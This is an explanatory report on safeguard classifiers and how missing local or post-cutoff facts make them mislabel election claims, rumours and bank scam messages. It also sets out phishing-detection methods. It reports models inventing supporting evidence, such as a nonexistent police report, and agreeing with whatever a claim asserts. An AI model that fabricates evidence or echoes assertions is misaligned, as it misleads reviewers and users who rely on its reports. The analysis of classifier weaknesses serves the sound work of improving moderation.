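# Harm Detection When the Classifier Lacks Local Factual Knowledge

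## Why can the text alone not settle whether a message is harmful?

Automated harm detection uses software to decide whether a message breaks a set of written rules. Online platforms run it over posts and private messages to find scams, incitement and false claims, and AI companies run it over what people type into a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back. For many messages, the words are enough to decide. A request for bomb-making instructions, for example, means the same thing in any country and any year. Other messages are harmful or harmless depending on facts outside the text, such as whether an election takes place on the date given, or whether a killing that people are angry about happened. A *deciding fact* is a fact that is absent from the message and would change the correct label if it were different. Many deciding facts are part of *local knowledge*, meaning knowledge of the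 places, institutions, people, events and current word meanings of a particular community.

The message "Nigeria's presidential election is on Saturday 20 February 2027" was accurate and useful on 13 February 2026, when Amupitan (2026), chairman of the Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC), announced that date in *Press Conference by the INEC Chairman, Professor Joash O. Amupitan*. After a new Electoral Act replaced the old one, INEC moved the vote to 16 January 2027, as Oliji reported in *INEC Issues Revised Timetable for 2027 General Election*. INEC's *Full Election Calendar* also gives the January date. Anyone who trusts the old message now will arrive at the polling station five weeks late. A false message can also become true. In *No Time Table Released Yet for 2027 General Election* (2026), dated 2 January, INEC called reports that it had released a timetable "false and misleading",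 but it released one six weeks later.

Whether a message is true can depend on place as well as time. "You need photo ID to vote on 7 May" was true in England in 2026 but false in Scotland and Wales. The Electoral Commission explained that the English local and mayoral elections required ID, while the Scottish Parliament and Senedd elections on the same day did not. In *Everything you need to know about voter ID*, the campaign group HOPE not hate told readers that photo ID was mandatory for the 7 May elections, on a page that also listed the Scottish and Welsh ones. The advice was plainly well meant, but a voter in Scotland without ID could have read it and stayed at home.

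### How a safeguard model turns a message into a label

A *safeguard model* labels messages, or the inputs and outputs of an AI system, as safe or harmful under a *policy*, a set of written rules that define which content counts as a violation. Most recent safeguard models are language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) that a developer has retrained for this one task.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) described a design that Meta has kept through several later versions. The model receives one block of text with four parts: the numbered categories of forbidden content, an instruction to assess either the user's or the assistant's messages, the conversation itself, and the format for the answer. It then writes "safe" or "unsafe", and if it writes "unsafe", it adds the codes of the categories it identifies as violated. Because it is a language model, it assigns a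 probability to each possible first word before writing one. The probability of "unsafe" serves as a score, and whoever runs the system chooses the threshold above which a message counts as harmful.

Llama Guard's elections category covers "factually incorrect information about electoral systems and processes", including the time, place or manner of voting. To apply it to the Nigerian message, the model has to compare the date in the message with the real one. The prompt template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has slots for the categories and the conversation, but none for today's date, the sender's country or a page from the electoral commission. A developer could add this information to the category descriptions, which are free text. Otherwise the real date has to come from the model's training.

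OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts traditional classifiers with newer models that read the policy directly. A traditional classifier is not given the policy. It learns the rules from thousands of labelled examples, so the developer must retrain it when the policy changes. The gpt-oss-safeguard models read the developer's policy with each message and reason in writing before they answer, so a company can change a rule and enforce it the same day. But they can account for a changed fact only if somebody notices the change and writes it into the policy.

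A safeguard model gets almost all its knowledge of the world from the general model it is built on, which learned from a very large body of text. Developers then *fine-tune* that model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of labelled examples. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on three quarters of the 13,997 labelled prompts and responses they had collected. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists training sets for other safeguard models that range from 10,500 to 1.91 million examples.

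Even the large training sets mostly teach a model what the policy counts as harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a set of over 1.19 million examples, which a team at Alibaba's Qwen project built partly by generating pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake". These pairs keep the model from treating the word "make" as a sign of danger, but in every pair like this the text alone is enough to determine the label. Larger Qwen models supplied preliminary labels by vote, so those labels could not add local facts that the models didn't know. The team also produced part of its multilingual data by machine translation into 15 further languages. Translating the bomb question into Thai gives the model more Thai text to learn from but adds no facts about Thailand.

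A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. OpenRouter's page *Meta: LlamaGuard 2 8B* lists the model's release date as 13 May 2024 and its knowledge cutoff as 31 December 2023, so it was more than four months out of date at release. Fine-tuning does little to update a model's knowledge. According to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, a hosted version of Meta's documentation, Meta made Llama Guard 4 by removing parts of Llama 4 Scout and did no additional pretraining before training it to classify. Meta released it on 29 April 2025, more than nine months before INEC had fixed any date for the presidential vote, so no change to its threshold or policy wording could make it supply the right date.

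*Retrieval* means fetching documents when a message arrives and giving the model both. It is the obvious way to give a model facts from after its training cutoff. Some safeguard models already work with fetched documents, but for a different purpose. IBM built its Granite Guardian models partly to detect hallucinations in systems that answer from retrieved text.

A model that lacks a fact may give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard includes results on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, with no internet access. The larger model answered 14.2% of the questions correctly and 82.2% incorrectly, and gave no answer to under 4%. The smaller model answered 7.2% correctly and 89.6% incorrectly. OpenAI ran the test with the models in chat mode, a use it advises against, so the figures do not carry over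 directly to classification. Still, they give reason to doubt that the models can reliably judge messages that depend on facts they do not know, such as election dates.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can go wrong in two ways. A *miss* is a harmful item labelled safe, and a *false alarm* is a harmless item labelled harmful. Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, 100 of them harmful, and the classifier flags 120 (the numbers are invented):

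| | Flagged as harmful | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 40 (false alarms) | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80/120, or about 67%. *Recall* is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 80/100, or 80%. *F1* is their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 by flagging everything. Accuracy in this example is much higher, at 94%, but a program that labelled every message safe would score 90%.

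All of these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises recall but usually reduces precision. *AUPRC*, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises performance over all thresholds in one number. Its chance level equals the share of harmful items in the test, so how good a score is depends on the test. In Inan and colleagues' data, only 166 of the 13,997 prompts fell under guns and illegal weapons, so guessing would score about 0.012 and Llama Guard's 0.798 is a strong result. On a test where 80% of items were harmful, 0.798 would be no better than guessing.

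### The lowest error a text-only classifier can reach

Write the correct label as a function of three things:

y = f(x, π, w)

where x is the text, π the policy and w the state of the world, meaning all the facts that bear on the case. A text-only classifier computes some other function, g(x, π). If two states of the world give different correct labels for the same text and policy, g returns the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them.

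How much error this causes depends on how the cases are mixed. Gather all the messages with identical text and let p be the share of them that are harmful. A classifier that labels the whole group harmful is wrong on the harmless ones, a share of 1 − p. If it labels the whole group safe, it is wrong on a share p. Tossing a coin does not help: a classifier that says "harmful" with probability q has an expected error of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which always lies between those two values. The best it can do on the group is the smaller of the two, and over all traffic:

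lowest possible error = average of min(p, 1 − p)

with each message counted once. Statisticians know this floor as the Bayes error.

Suppose 1,000 people receive the same text about a blocked bank card, and 700 of the copies come from fraudsters while 300 come from the bank. The best text-only rule flags them all and is wrong 300 times, or 30%. More parameters, more training examples and longer reasoning can't reduce this error, because the classifier still has only the text to work from. Identical texts also get identical scores, so no threshold can separate the fraudulent copies from the real ones. Within this group, any text-only classifier has an AUPRC of 0.70, which is the chance level.

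Overall accuracy can hide a high error rate in such a group. If the ambiguous bank texts make up 100 of every 1,000 messages and wording settles the other 900, the best possible text-only classifier still makes 30 errors per 1,000. Its overall accuracy is 97%, but it gets 30% of the bank texts wrong.

The rule with the fewest errors may still be a bad one. If only 5% of the copies are fraudulent, letting them all through gives the lowest possible error rate, 5%, but catches no fraud. An operator who considers a miss c times as bad as a false alarm should flag the group whenever the fraudulent share p is above 1/(1 + c). At c = 20 that threshold is just under 5%, so the operator should flag every copy and accept being wrong 95% of the time. Both policies are awful, but a classifier that sees only the text has to treat every copy alike, so it must choose one of them.

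A real safeguard model is not quite text-only, because its weights hold a snapshot of the world at its training cutoff, w₀. For facts that are well documented and have not changed since, w₀ matches w, and the model can label the message correctly without outside information. The floor still applies to what the snapshot lacks: recent events, facts too local or obscure for the training data, and anything that differs from one recipient to another. In the voter ID case, the weights may contain the law of every part of the United Kingdom but not where the reader lives. Real messages also come with a sender, a link and a time of arrival. Adding any of these to x supplies more facts, which can split a mixed group into purer ones and lower the floor.

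### Four gaps that produce the same wrong label

The phrase "lacks local context" covers at least four different faults that can lead a safeguard model to mislabel a message from Lagos or Glasgow, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. In the notation above, each fault corresponds to a different part of f(x, π, w).

A missing fact is a fault in w. The model correctly interprets both the Nigerian message and the rule against false voting information, but it has no information that the vote has moved to January. Given the new date, it would label the message correctly.

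A model may instead misread the language of the message x. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. This was again a chat test rather than a classification test, but a model that scores 25 points lower on the same questions in Yoruba will probably also misread some Yoruba messages about elections, even if it is given the correct date. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* lists Hindi and Thai as supported languages, but English is the only one of Nigeria's main languages on the list.

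A model can also have the right facts and interpret the words correctly but apply a norm that the community does not share, in which case the fault lies in π. A joke at the expense of a king is ordinary humour in one country and a grave offence in another, and no further fact about the king will resolve the difference. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a safeguard model with an adjustable policy, acknowledges that its default rules may not capture the cultural or legal nuances of every region. The boundary with missing facts is sometimes blurry, since what a country's law forbids is a fact, but whether a platform should enforce that law is a question of norms. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whom one asks. The Qwen team built it by training stricter and looser versions of a classifier and marking the examples on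 which they disagreed. An outdated election date shared by both versions would not cause such a disagreement, so the label does not reliably identify messages with a missing fact.

Finally, the model can have everything it needs and still misapply the rule, which is a fault in f. Llama Guard's defamation category covers only statements that are both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. A model misapplies this rule if it flags a false story about a politician even though it has the information that he died in 1950. These errors seem common. On an internal OpenAI test that supplied several policies at once, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got every label right for only 46.3% of inputs. The scoring is harsh, since one wrong label fails the whole input. With ten policies, a model that was independently right 93% of the time on each would score about 48%. OpenAI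 also did not break the failures down by cause, so missing facts may explain some of them.

One message can involve several of these gaps at once, as a Yoruba post with an outdated date would. A raw error rate on local content does not show which gap caused the errors, so researchers need tests that isolate each one.

### What developers say about missing facts

Meta has acknowledged this problem from the start. The first limitation Inan and colleagues listed for Llama Guard is that its common-sense knowledge is limited by its training data, so it may misjudge matters beyond that data. They listed English-only fine-tuning and incomplete coverage of the policy as separate problems, which is close to the division above.

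Meta's later documentation is more specific. For Llama Guard 3, Meta warns that some categories, such as defamation, intellectual property and elections, "may require factual, up-to-date knowledge". The Llama Guard 4 documentation, as reproduced by NVIDIA, contains the same warning. For both models, Meta recommends "more complex systems" for users who are highly sensitive to these harms, but doesn't describe what such a system would contain. It calls its own model a good baseline for generic use. The need for facts is easiest to see in Meta's three examples, because two of the definitions mention falsehood and copying a work may be lawful or not depending on who holds the rights. Meta doesn't list fraud or violent crime, but whether a text from a bank or a rumour of a murder is harmful can depend just as much on facts.

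Similar warnings are hard to find for newer models from other developers. OpenAI names two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard: a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform it, and it is slow and expensive to run. The Qwen team discusses attacks, cultural bias and generalisation, although one of its categories covers political falsehoods that are "demonstrably untrue", which requires someone or something to establish that a claim is false. *YuFeng-XGuard* raises concerns about regional norms and ambiguous rules. For its Nemotron 3 Content Safety model, NVIDIA mentions restrictions on images and the general possibility of misclassification. The notes for IBM's model in Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* restrict it to English and advise testing custom criteria before use.

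The newer models do not necessarily handle missing facts better. The SimpleQA results suggest that gpt-oss-safeguard handles them worse, and they appear in the same report as its two stated limitations. The lack of a warning about this is partly excusable because a model that accepts any policy has no fixed list of categories to attach one to, and whether facts matter depends on what the customer writes. But OpenAI's suggested uses include a product-review site that screens for reviews likely to be fake. An invented review can match an honest one word for word and differ only in whether the reviewer ever used the product.

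## What happens when a claim concerns events the model never saw?

A safeguard model that judges a claim about last week's news from its training alone can make two kinds of error. It may accept an invented story because the story resembles real events (a miss), or reject a true report because nothing in its training data matches it (a false alarm).

*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a test of fact-checking in Chinese, includes an example of a false claim that a model missed. A story dated 14 August 2024 claimed that a butcher in Jilin Province had killed 12 people over a land dispute. Police investigated and found no such case; internet users had made it up to attract traffic. Baichuan4-Turbo, a Chinese commercial model with a training cutoff of April 2024, classified the story as not a rumour. Its explanation cited a nonexistent police report describing the suspect's resentment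 over the land, and said that the authorities had confirmed the 12 deaths.

A model can also reject a true report. On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several AI assistants about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity answered that Maduro was still president as of late 2025 and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a training cutoff of September 2024, but when the Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The Tow Center therefore blamed the failure to search more than the old training data, according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026), on which it was a partner. According to Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking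 news*, Claude and Google's assistant didn't make the mistake. The Tow Center's judgment of the product seems fair, but the wrong answers still show what a model may do with a true report when it doesn't search, and a model like Llama Guard can't search.

Both errors are what one would expect from a model that judges claims by plausibility. Its weights contain nothing about either real events after the cutoff or invented ones, so it can only tell them apart by how they sound, and a murder over land sounds more ordinary than the seizure of a sitting president. Plausibility is a decent guide on average, but it fails when an invented event is mundane or a real one is surprising, and people who fabricate rumours have an incentive to make them believable.

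### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

To measure how much the cutoff matters, Guo and colleagues collected 20,435 claims (10,497 true and 9,938 false) published between March 2017 and October 2024, from sources such as Chinese rumour-refutation sites and news agencies. For each of 19 models, they split the claims into those published before and after that model's cutoff. The models had to label each claim "rumour" or "non-rumour" from memory.

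The models that Guo and colleagues class as closed averaged 81.9% accuracy on claims from before the cutoff and 73.1% on claims from after it. The open models, which anyone can download, averaged 71.0% before and 66.7% after. GPT-4o had the best average in both conditions, but its accuracy still fell ten points, from 86.2% before its cutoff to 76.2% after.

A program that called every claim true would score about 51%, so 73.1% is a respectable result for models that supposedly lack the facts. One reason is that many recent claims don't depend on recent facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) found in a newer collection that some claims fact-checked in late 2025 concerned historical events or established policies already in the models' training data. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) gives rough proportions. Of the 240 false claims in its test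 set about events after a model's cutoff, the model classified 122 as refutable from general knowledge and 108 as claims it had no reliable basis for judging. In the larger pool of 800 claims, the share with no reliable basis was only 17% for rumours about the 2024 World Economic Forum, a favourite subject of older conspiracy theories, but 55–63% for events such as the Paris Olympics and the Baltimore bridge collapse. These classifications are the model's own accounts of what it relied on, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

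The 81.9% figure probably overstates performance. Many of the claims came from sites that publish refutations, so a model with a later cutoff may have been trained on those refutations. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) identifies such memorised outcomes as one of two leaks that inflate misinformation detectors' test results. Both figures therefore mix claims that a model could work out, claims it could recall from training and claims it could only guess at. Models probably score below 73.1% on claims that can only be judged with knowledge of a new event.

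It is less clear which of the two errors was more common. Guo and colleagues write that the smaller open models labelled most claims as misinformation, but their results by subject are hard to reconcile with that. Of the 1,569 claims about culture, 79% were true, so a model that labelled more than half of them as misinformation could have judged at most 71% correctly. Qwen-2.5-7B judged 82.75% correctly. Its F1 on them was only 28%, which fits a model that accepts nearly every claim and so catches few of the false ones.

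### Invented evidence

Guo and colleagues also had eleven of the models explain their verdicts on 2,000 claims each. Annotators compared the 22,000 explanations with the evidence and found flaws in 4,891, of which 4,463 accompanied a wrong verdict. They sorted the flaws into seven types:

| Flaw | What it means | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Factual fabrication | Inventing support, such as a police report that doesn't exist | 1,703 |
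| Factual inconsistency | Getting a real, checkable fact wrong | 1,340 |
| Overgeneralised reasoning | Judging a specific claim from a broad impression | 716 |
| Under-informativeness | Being so cautious that the answer is no help | 451 |
| Context inconsistency | Misreading the claim | 362 |
| Logical inconsistency | Self-contradiction, or a sum that doesn't add up | 314 |
| Instruction inconsistency | Not doing the task | 5 |

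Some of these flaws have little to do with missing facts. GPT-4o rejected a true statement that antibiotics can treat Covid-19 patients who also have a bacterial infection, because it ignored the condition about bacteria. Fabrication, the most common flaw at 35% of the total, is more closely tied to the training cutoff. Guo and colleagues report that the two factual types of flaw together were 9% more common on claims from after the cutoff. In a sample of 100 breaking news claims, many models relied on stock phrases about official statements and wide media coverage.

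The test encouraged this because its prompt required five factual statements before the verdict and gave no third option for claims the models could not judge. A model with no facts to give had to either disobey the prompt or make something up.

The wording of a claim also mattered. Guo and colleagues took 200 claims for which GPT-4o had fabricated support and reworded them to say that the event had not happened. GPT-4o still fabricated support in 93% of cases, and in 57% its explanation changed to agree with the new version. When they turned the claims into questions, fabrication dropped to 14%. So the model was mostly supporting whatever the text asserted. This is a problem for moderation because people usually state rumours as assertions. A safeguard model that reasons in writing, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, could also give a human reviewer an invented police report as grounds for leaving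 a rumour up.

### Do newer models do better?

Developers have since replaced all the models in this test with better ones, so its percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The nearest equivalent from 2026 is *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models on 4,392 claims about news events of November 2025. The models had to label each claim real, fake or ambiguous, so guessing would score about 33%. Given only evidence at least three days older than the event, the five best models scored between 48% and 56%. With evidence up to three days after the event, they scored between 77% and 82%. One of the five, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 55.8% to 81.8%. It is the general model from which OpenAI made the larger gpt-oss-safeguard.

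Unlike CANDY, LiveFact supplies evidence instead of testing memory, uses claims written by an OpenAI model, and draws mostly on English-language outlets with a global reach. Xu and colleagues warn that the early scores may reflect guesses about what sounds likely. Even so, the same models gained more than 20 points on the same claims once the news arrived, which is a cleaner comparison than one between older and newer claims.

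Memory alone is still not enough for newer models. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC News reports in February 2026. Accuracy was 89–97% with web search and 51–61% without it, which is still far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Accuracy was much lower on open questions in *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), where GPT-5.6 Luna without search correctly answered only 24 of 103 questions about facts that had changed after mid-February 2026. The questions were different, but the answer format probably explains part of the gap, since a model can judge which of the listed options is most plausible. A classifier that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" has even fewer options, so it can look well informed when it is guessing.

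Models also still accept invented details, even when they can search. Suzgun and colleagues altered details of real news events and wrote questions that assumed the false versions were true. Models that had scored 88–96% on accurate questions scored 19–70% on these, and the weakest accepted the false detail 64% of the time.

### The cutoff is not one date

Splitting claims at a model's cutoff assumes that the model knows about events before that date. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. It scored each answer from 0 to 2 and used a statistical method to find the dates when a model's scores dropped.

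Some models had more than one such date. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025 matches only the second drop. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main training data may have ended in early 2023 and that later training added a more limited selection. Refusals complicate this reading, because Claude declined to answer 29% of questions in the first period and 47% in the second. If a refusal scored zero, the answers it did give averaged about 1.75 in both periods. Claude may have known fewer of the events in the second period, or it may have been more reluctant to answer questions about them.

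The results for gpt-oss-120b show a single drop in September 2023, ten months before the cutoff attributed to OpenAI. The model declined only 32% of the later questions and tried to answer the rest.

A model's cutoff date can also depend on the subject. Pęzik and colleagues put the likely cutoff of Llama 3.3 at October 2023, close to the official date of December 2023. But *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), which tested knowledge of financial facts, found that the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance after the second quarter of 2021. The tests' different methods alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than two years.

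In medicine there may be no clear boundary. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built a test called TempoMed-Bench from clinical guidelines that had changed between editions. Each of its 721 questions offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". Models chose the current recommendation less often for newer guidelines, and the decline was roughly linear, with no sharp fall at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training text because other writers have had less time to cite it.

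When GPT-5 got these questions wrong, it tended to give the outdated recommendation. It chose that answer 15.1% of the time and the two other wrong answers only 2.9% of the time. Similarly, a model whose training data includes both of INEC's announcements of Nigeria's election date could still favour February 2027 if more pages mention it.

### Real papers that models call fabricated

A later cutoff should at least reduce false alarms on recent material. The best evidence on this comes from academic citations. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, asked models whether bibliography entries were real or fabricated, without letting them look anything up. This is how often some of the models called a real paper fabricated:

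| Model | Training cutoff | Papers from 2021–2023 | Papers from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 at the latest | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | October 2025 at the latest | 7.2% | 7.3% |

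Kim and colleagues conclude that a recent cutoff is "necessary but insufficient". "Insufficient" is well supported. Qwen3-235B has training data up to June 2025 but still rejected four out of five real papers from 2024 and 2025. The two Gemini models share a cutoff but differ by more than 34 points, so something else in their training must matter. The cutoff limits what a model can have read, while other training affects how it treats what it doesn't recognise. "Necessary" is harder to defend, since Gemini 2.5 Pro raised fewer false alarms than GPT-5.4 even though its cutoff is seven months earlier.

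The two Claude models may have done well because they had memorised the entries for the real papers, which came from a public database that may have been in their training data. Kim and colleagues ran extra checks that suggest Opus 4.7's result reflects better judgement, but they could not rule out memory. They also found that rewording the prompt could change a model's false alarm rate by 10 to 37 points but barely changed the ranking of the models, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

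False alarms on this scale can make a detector useless, because most of what it checks is genuine. Kim and colleagues consider it realistic that 2% of references are fabricated. If so, their results for recent papers imply that only about one in 40 of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct, compared with one in six for Claude Opus 4.7.

These error rates were measured on medical guidelines and citations, not harmful messages, so they do not transfer to moderation, though the mechanisms behind them probably do. A safeguard model can rely on an outdated fact or treat an unfamiliar event as fake, even when its developer advertises a recent cutoff. Which error is more common probably depends on the instructions. Kim and colleagues told models to look for fabrications, which encourages them to treat anything unfamiliar as suspect. A policy that bans "false reports of violence" might have a similar effect,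 while one that bans only reports "known to be false" would make the model more likely to allow invented reports.

### Why small places are hard even before the cutoff

These measurements mostly concern well-documented facts. The news stories behind LLMLagBench each appeared in about ten outlets on average, and its questions come from 11 American and British publications. A model learns a fact more reliably when many documents repeat it. A national election produces thousands of pages, but a killing in a small town may produce two paragraphs in a local paper, in a language that is rare in the training data. The only correction of a false rumour may be a single police notice. A model may have learned no more about such an event than about one that happened after its training cutoff.

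The CANDY results by subject fit this explanation. After the cutoff, average accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 66.0% on "disasters" and from 74.2% to 71.5% on "society", compared with a fall from 83.9% to 71.5% on "culture". Guo and colleagues treat disasters and society, which cover local crimes, accidents and emergencies, as the most time-sensitive categories, so the cutoff should have mattered most there. GPT-4o's figures for these two categories are identical before and after the cutoff, which looks like a copying error, but without GPT-4o the falls are still only about three and four points. The models seem to have known little about such events even when they happened before the cutoff.

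Suzgun and colleagues found a similar weakness in chatbots that could search the web. All six did worst on questions from BBC Hindi, averaging 79% compared with 89–91% for the other services. The Hindi failures often involved village-level incidents and local administrative details. Part of the gap came from the mix of topics, and most errors occurred because the search didn't find the right page, so the results reflect what is easy to find online more than what is in the training data. But developers draw much of their training text from the same web. A newer model may well learn the date of Nigeria's presidential election and still have no record of a polling station that moved to the next village.

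## Which local facts separate a scam from a genuine message?

Suppose a customer of DBS, one of Singapore's largest banks, receives this message, followed by a link: "DBS: Your digital token has expired. Update it today to keep using your account." A digital token is the part of a banking app that approves logins and payments, and a bank could well send a reminder about one. The message is fictional but based on a real scam. In March, the Singapore Police Force (2026) warned that scammers were sending emails in the name of DBS and its POSB brand, telling customers that their token had expired and linking to a copy of the bank's website. Victims in at least 72 cases had lost S$484,000 since 15 January.

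To label this message, a model needs information about how one bank behaves, in particular whether it sends links and which web domain it uses. It doesn't need information about a news event, as it would for a rumour about a murder. For similar messages, the deciding fact may be which organisation handles the matter or which scripts fraudsters are using that month.

### Does the bank send links?

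In Singapore, a clickable link in an email or text that claims to be from a bank has been a clear sign of a scam since early 2022. Fraudsters had sent fake alerts through what looked like the official SMS channel of another bank, OCBC, and Malay Mail (2022) reported that at least 469 customers lost S$8.5 million. On 19 January 2022, the financial regulator and the banking association, MAS and ABS (2022), announced that banks would remove clickable links from emails and texts to retail customers within two weeks. That September, the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether MHA will Consider Partnering with* (2022) confirmed that a government committee had worked with the association to remove links from banks' texts. The police have since repeated the rule to the public, for texts in an advisory by the Singapore Police Force (2023) and for emails in the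 March 2026 warning.

Before the change, a link in a bank text was weak evidence of a scam. OCBC must have texted links to customers itself, because a statement from the regulator, carried by Finextra, lists ending the practice among the bank's steps against the scam. Bank texts with links were therefore a mix, like the 700 fraudulent and 300 genuine copies in the earlier example. Since February 2022, almost every such text to a retail customer in Singapore should be fraudulent. A safeguard model given this one-sentence rule can label the DBS message with near certainty. Without the rule, it has to judge by tone or by whatever it can tell from the link.

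The banks' rule doesn't cover government agencies, which may still text links when they consider it necessary, as they did to get people vaccinated against Covid-19. A model that applied the rule to every official text would therefore raise false alarms. Even among banks, MariBank tells customers only that it won't send links that require them to enter access codes or take any action, which seems to allow links to general information.

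Fraudsters can also avoid links. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Impersonating Dbs And Shopee Via Imessage* (2026) describes alerts about a pending transaction that urge people to call a fraudulent hotline. A model that checks only for links could pass such an alert, and would need the bank's real phone number to judge it. In *Review of use of SMS and Clickable Links* (2022), Teo had already told parliament that removing links would not stop scams that ask people to phone a number. According to JD Supra, the regulator has proposed guidelines against both links and phone numbers.

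### Domains, agencies and scripts

If an organisation does send links, the next thing to check is the domain. Singapore's government uses addresses ending in ".gov.sg" in its texts. Teo added that some genuine sites, such as joint projects with private organisations, have other endings, and that the government lists them on a separate page. A model given the ".gov.sg" rule but not the list would flag some of those sites.

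Sometimes the domain matters less than whether the named organisation would send the message at all. The Singapore Police Force (2026) reported texts in the name of the Royal Malaysia Police that demanded payment of outstanding road tolls. The Online Citizen's *Public warned of LTA and Royal Malaysia Police phishing scams targeting travellers* (2026) explained that the Malaysian police do not collect tolls by text message, plausible as the demand sounds, and that drivers pay through a system called Touch 'n Go. Other texts in the same wave used the sender name "LTA", which Singapore's Land Transport Authority once used. The government has since retired that name and now sends all its texts as "gov.sg". A model that learned from old, genuine LTA messages could still take the name as a sign of authenticity, even though it is now evidence of fraud.

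Scam scripts change faster than any of these other facts. In early 2024, fraudsters posing as Singaporean banks were offering fixed deposits (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Combating Fixed Deposit Scams that Arise*, 2024). Two years later, their messages were about expired tokens. Courier scams can spread within days. The Singapore Police Force counted at least 43 cases between 24 June and mid-July, with losses above S$259,000, and received at least 20 of the reports on a single day (*Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Impersonating Courier Companies*, 2026). By November, scammers were sending a new wave of messages through Apple's iMessage, telling people that their delivery information was incomplete, and victims had lost S$31,000 in about two weeks (AsiaOne, *Police warn of iMessage delivery phishing scams after victims lose over $31k*, 2026).

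Police forces often have the best record of current scam scripts, but they have reasons not to share it. Kim, Gim and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System*, built a collection of 185,300 cases with the Korean National Police, partly because slow blacklisting lets new text scams succeed before anyone blocks them. The researchers withhold the real scam conversations because fraudsters could use them to write new scripts. This precaution is sensible, but it also keeps the most useful examples from outside developers.

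### Checking a page against the brand it imitates

The domain check is the easiest of these to automate. *Reference-based phishing detection* applies it to the page behind a link, using a *brand knowledge base*, which is a list of brands with their logos and legitimate domains. For the DBS message it works like this:

1. Identify the brand whose logo or name the page displays, here DBS.
2. Look up the domains that DBS legitimately uses.
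3. If the page's domain is not among them, flag the page as phishing.

Let b be the brand that the detector identifies on page w, and let D(b) be the set of legitimate domains listed for b. The detector flags w if it identifies a brand b and the domain of w is not in D(b). Otherwise, including when it finds no brand, it labels the page harmless.

The method is precise because a fraudster can copy everything about a bank's page except its address. It also keeps working when scammers change their wording or design, since neither affects which domains the bank owns. But the detector can protect only the brands on its list. Two well-known detectors, Phishpedia and PhishIntention, used a list of 277 brands that their developers compiled by hand.

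In *KnowPhish*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) set out to build a much longer list automatically. They first compared two collections of phishing pages gathered about two years apart. Only 118 of the 391 brands in the later collection had appeared in the earlier one, but the industries had hardly changed. Fraudsters kept imitating banks, postal services, phone companies and the like, so a list of every organisation in those industries should include many future targets as well as past ones.

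Li and colleagues took all the organisations in high-risk categories such as "bank" from Wikidata, a free database of structured facts, then added organisations from vaguer categories such as "business" if their websites were popular. They needed the vaguer categories to include companies such as Singtel, a Singaporean phone company that Wikidata classified only as a "business", "public company" and "enterprise". For each brand, they collected alternative names, along with logos from Wikidata, the brand's own website and an image search. They also listed the brand's official domain, other popular domains with the same registered owner, and the domains of parent companies and subsidiaries. The resulting database, KnowPhish, covers about 20,000 brands.

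Their detector, KPD, uses a language model to find the brand name in a page's text when it can't match the logo. A smaller model first checks whether the page asks for login details, and KPD treats the page as harmless if it doesn't.

### What a longer list changed

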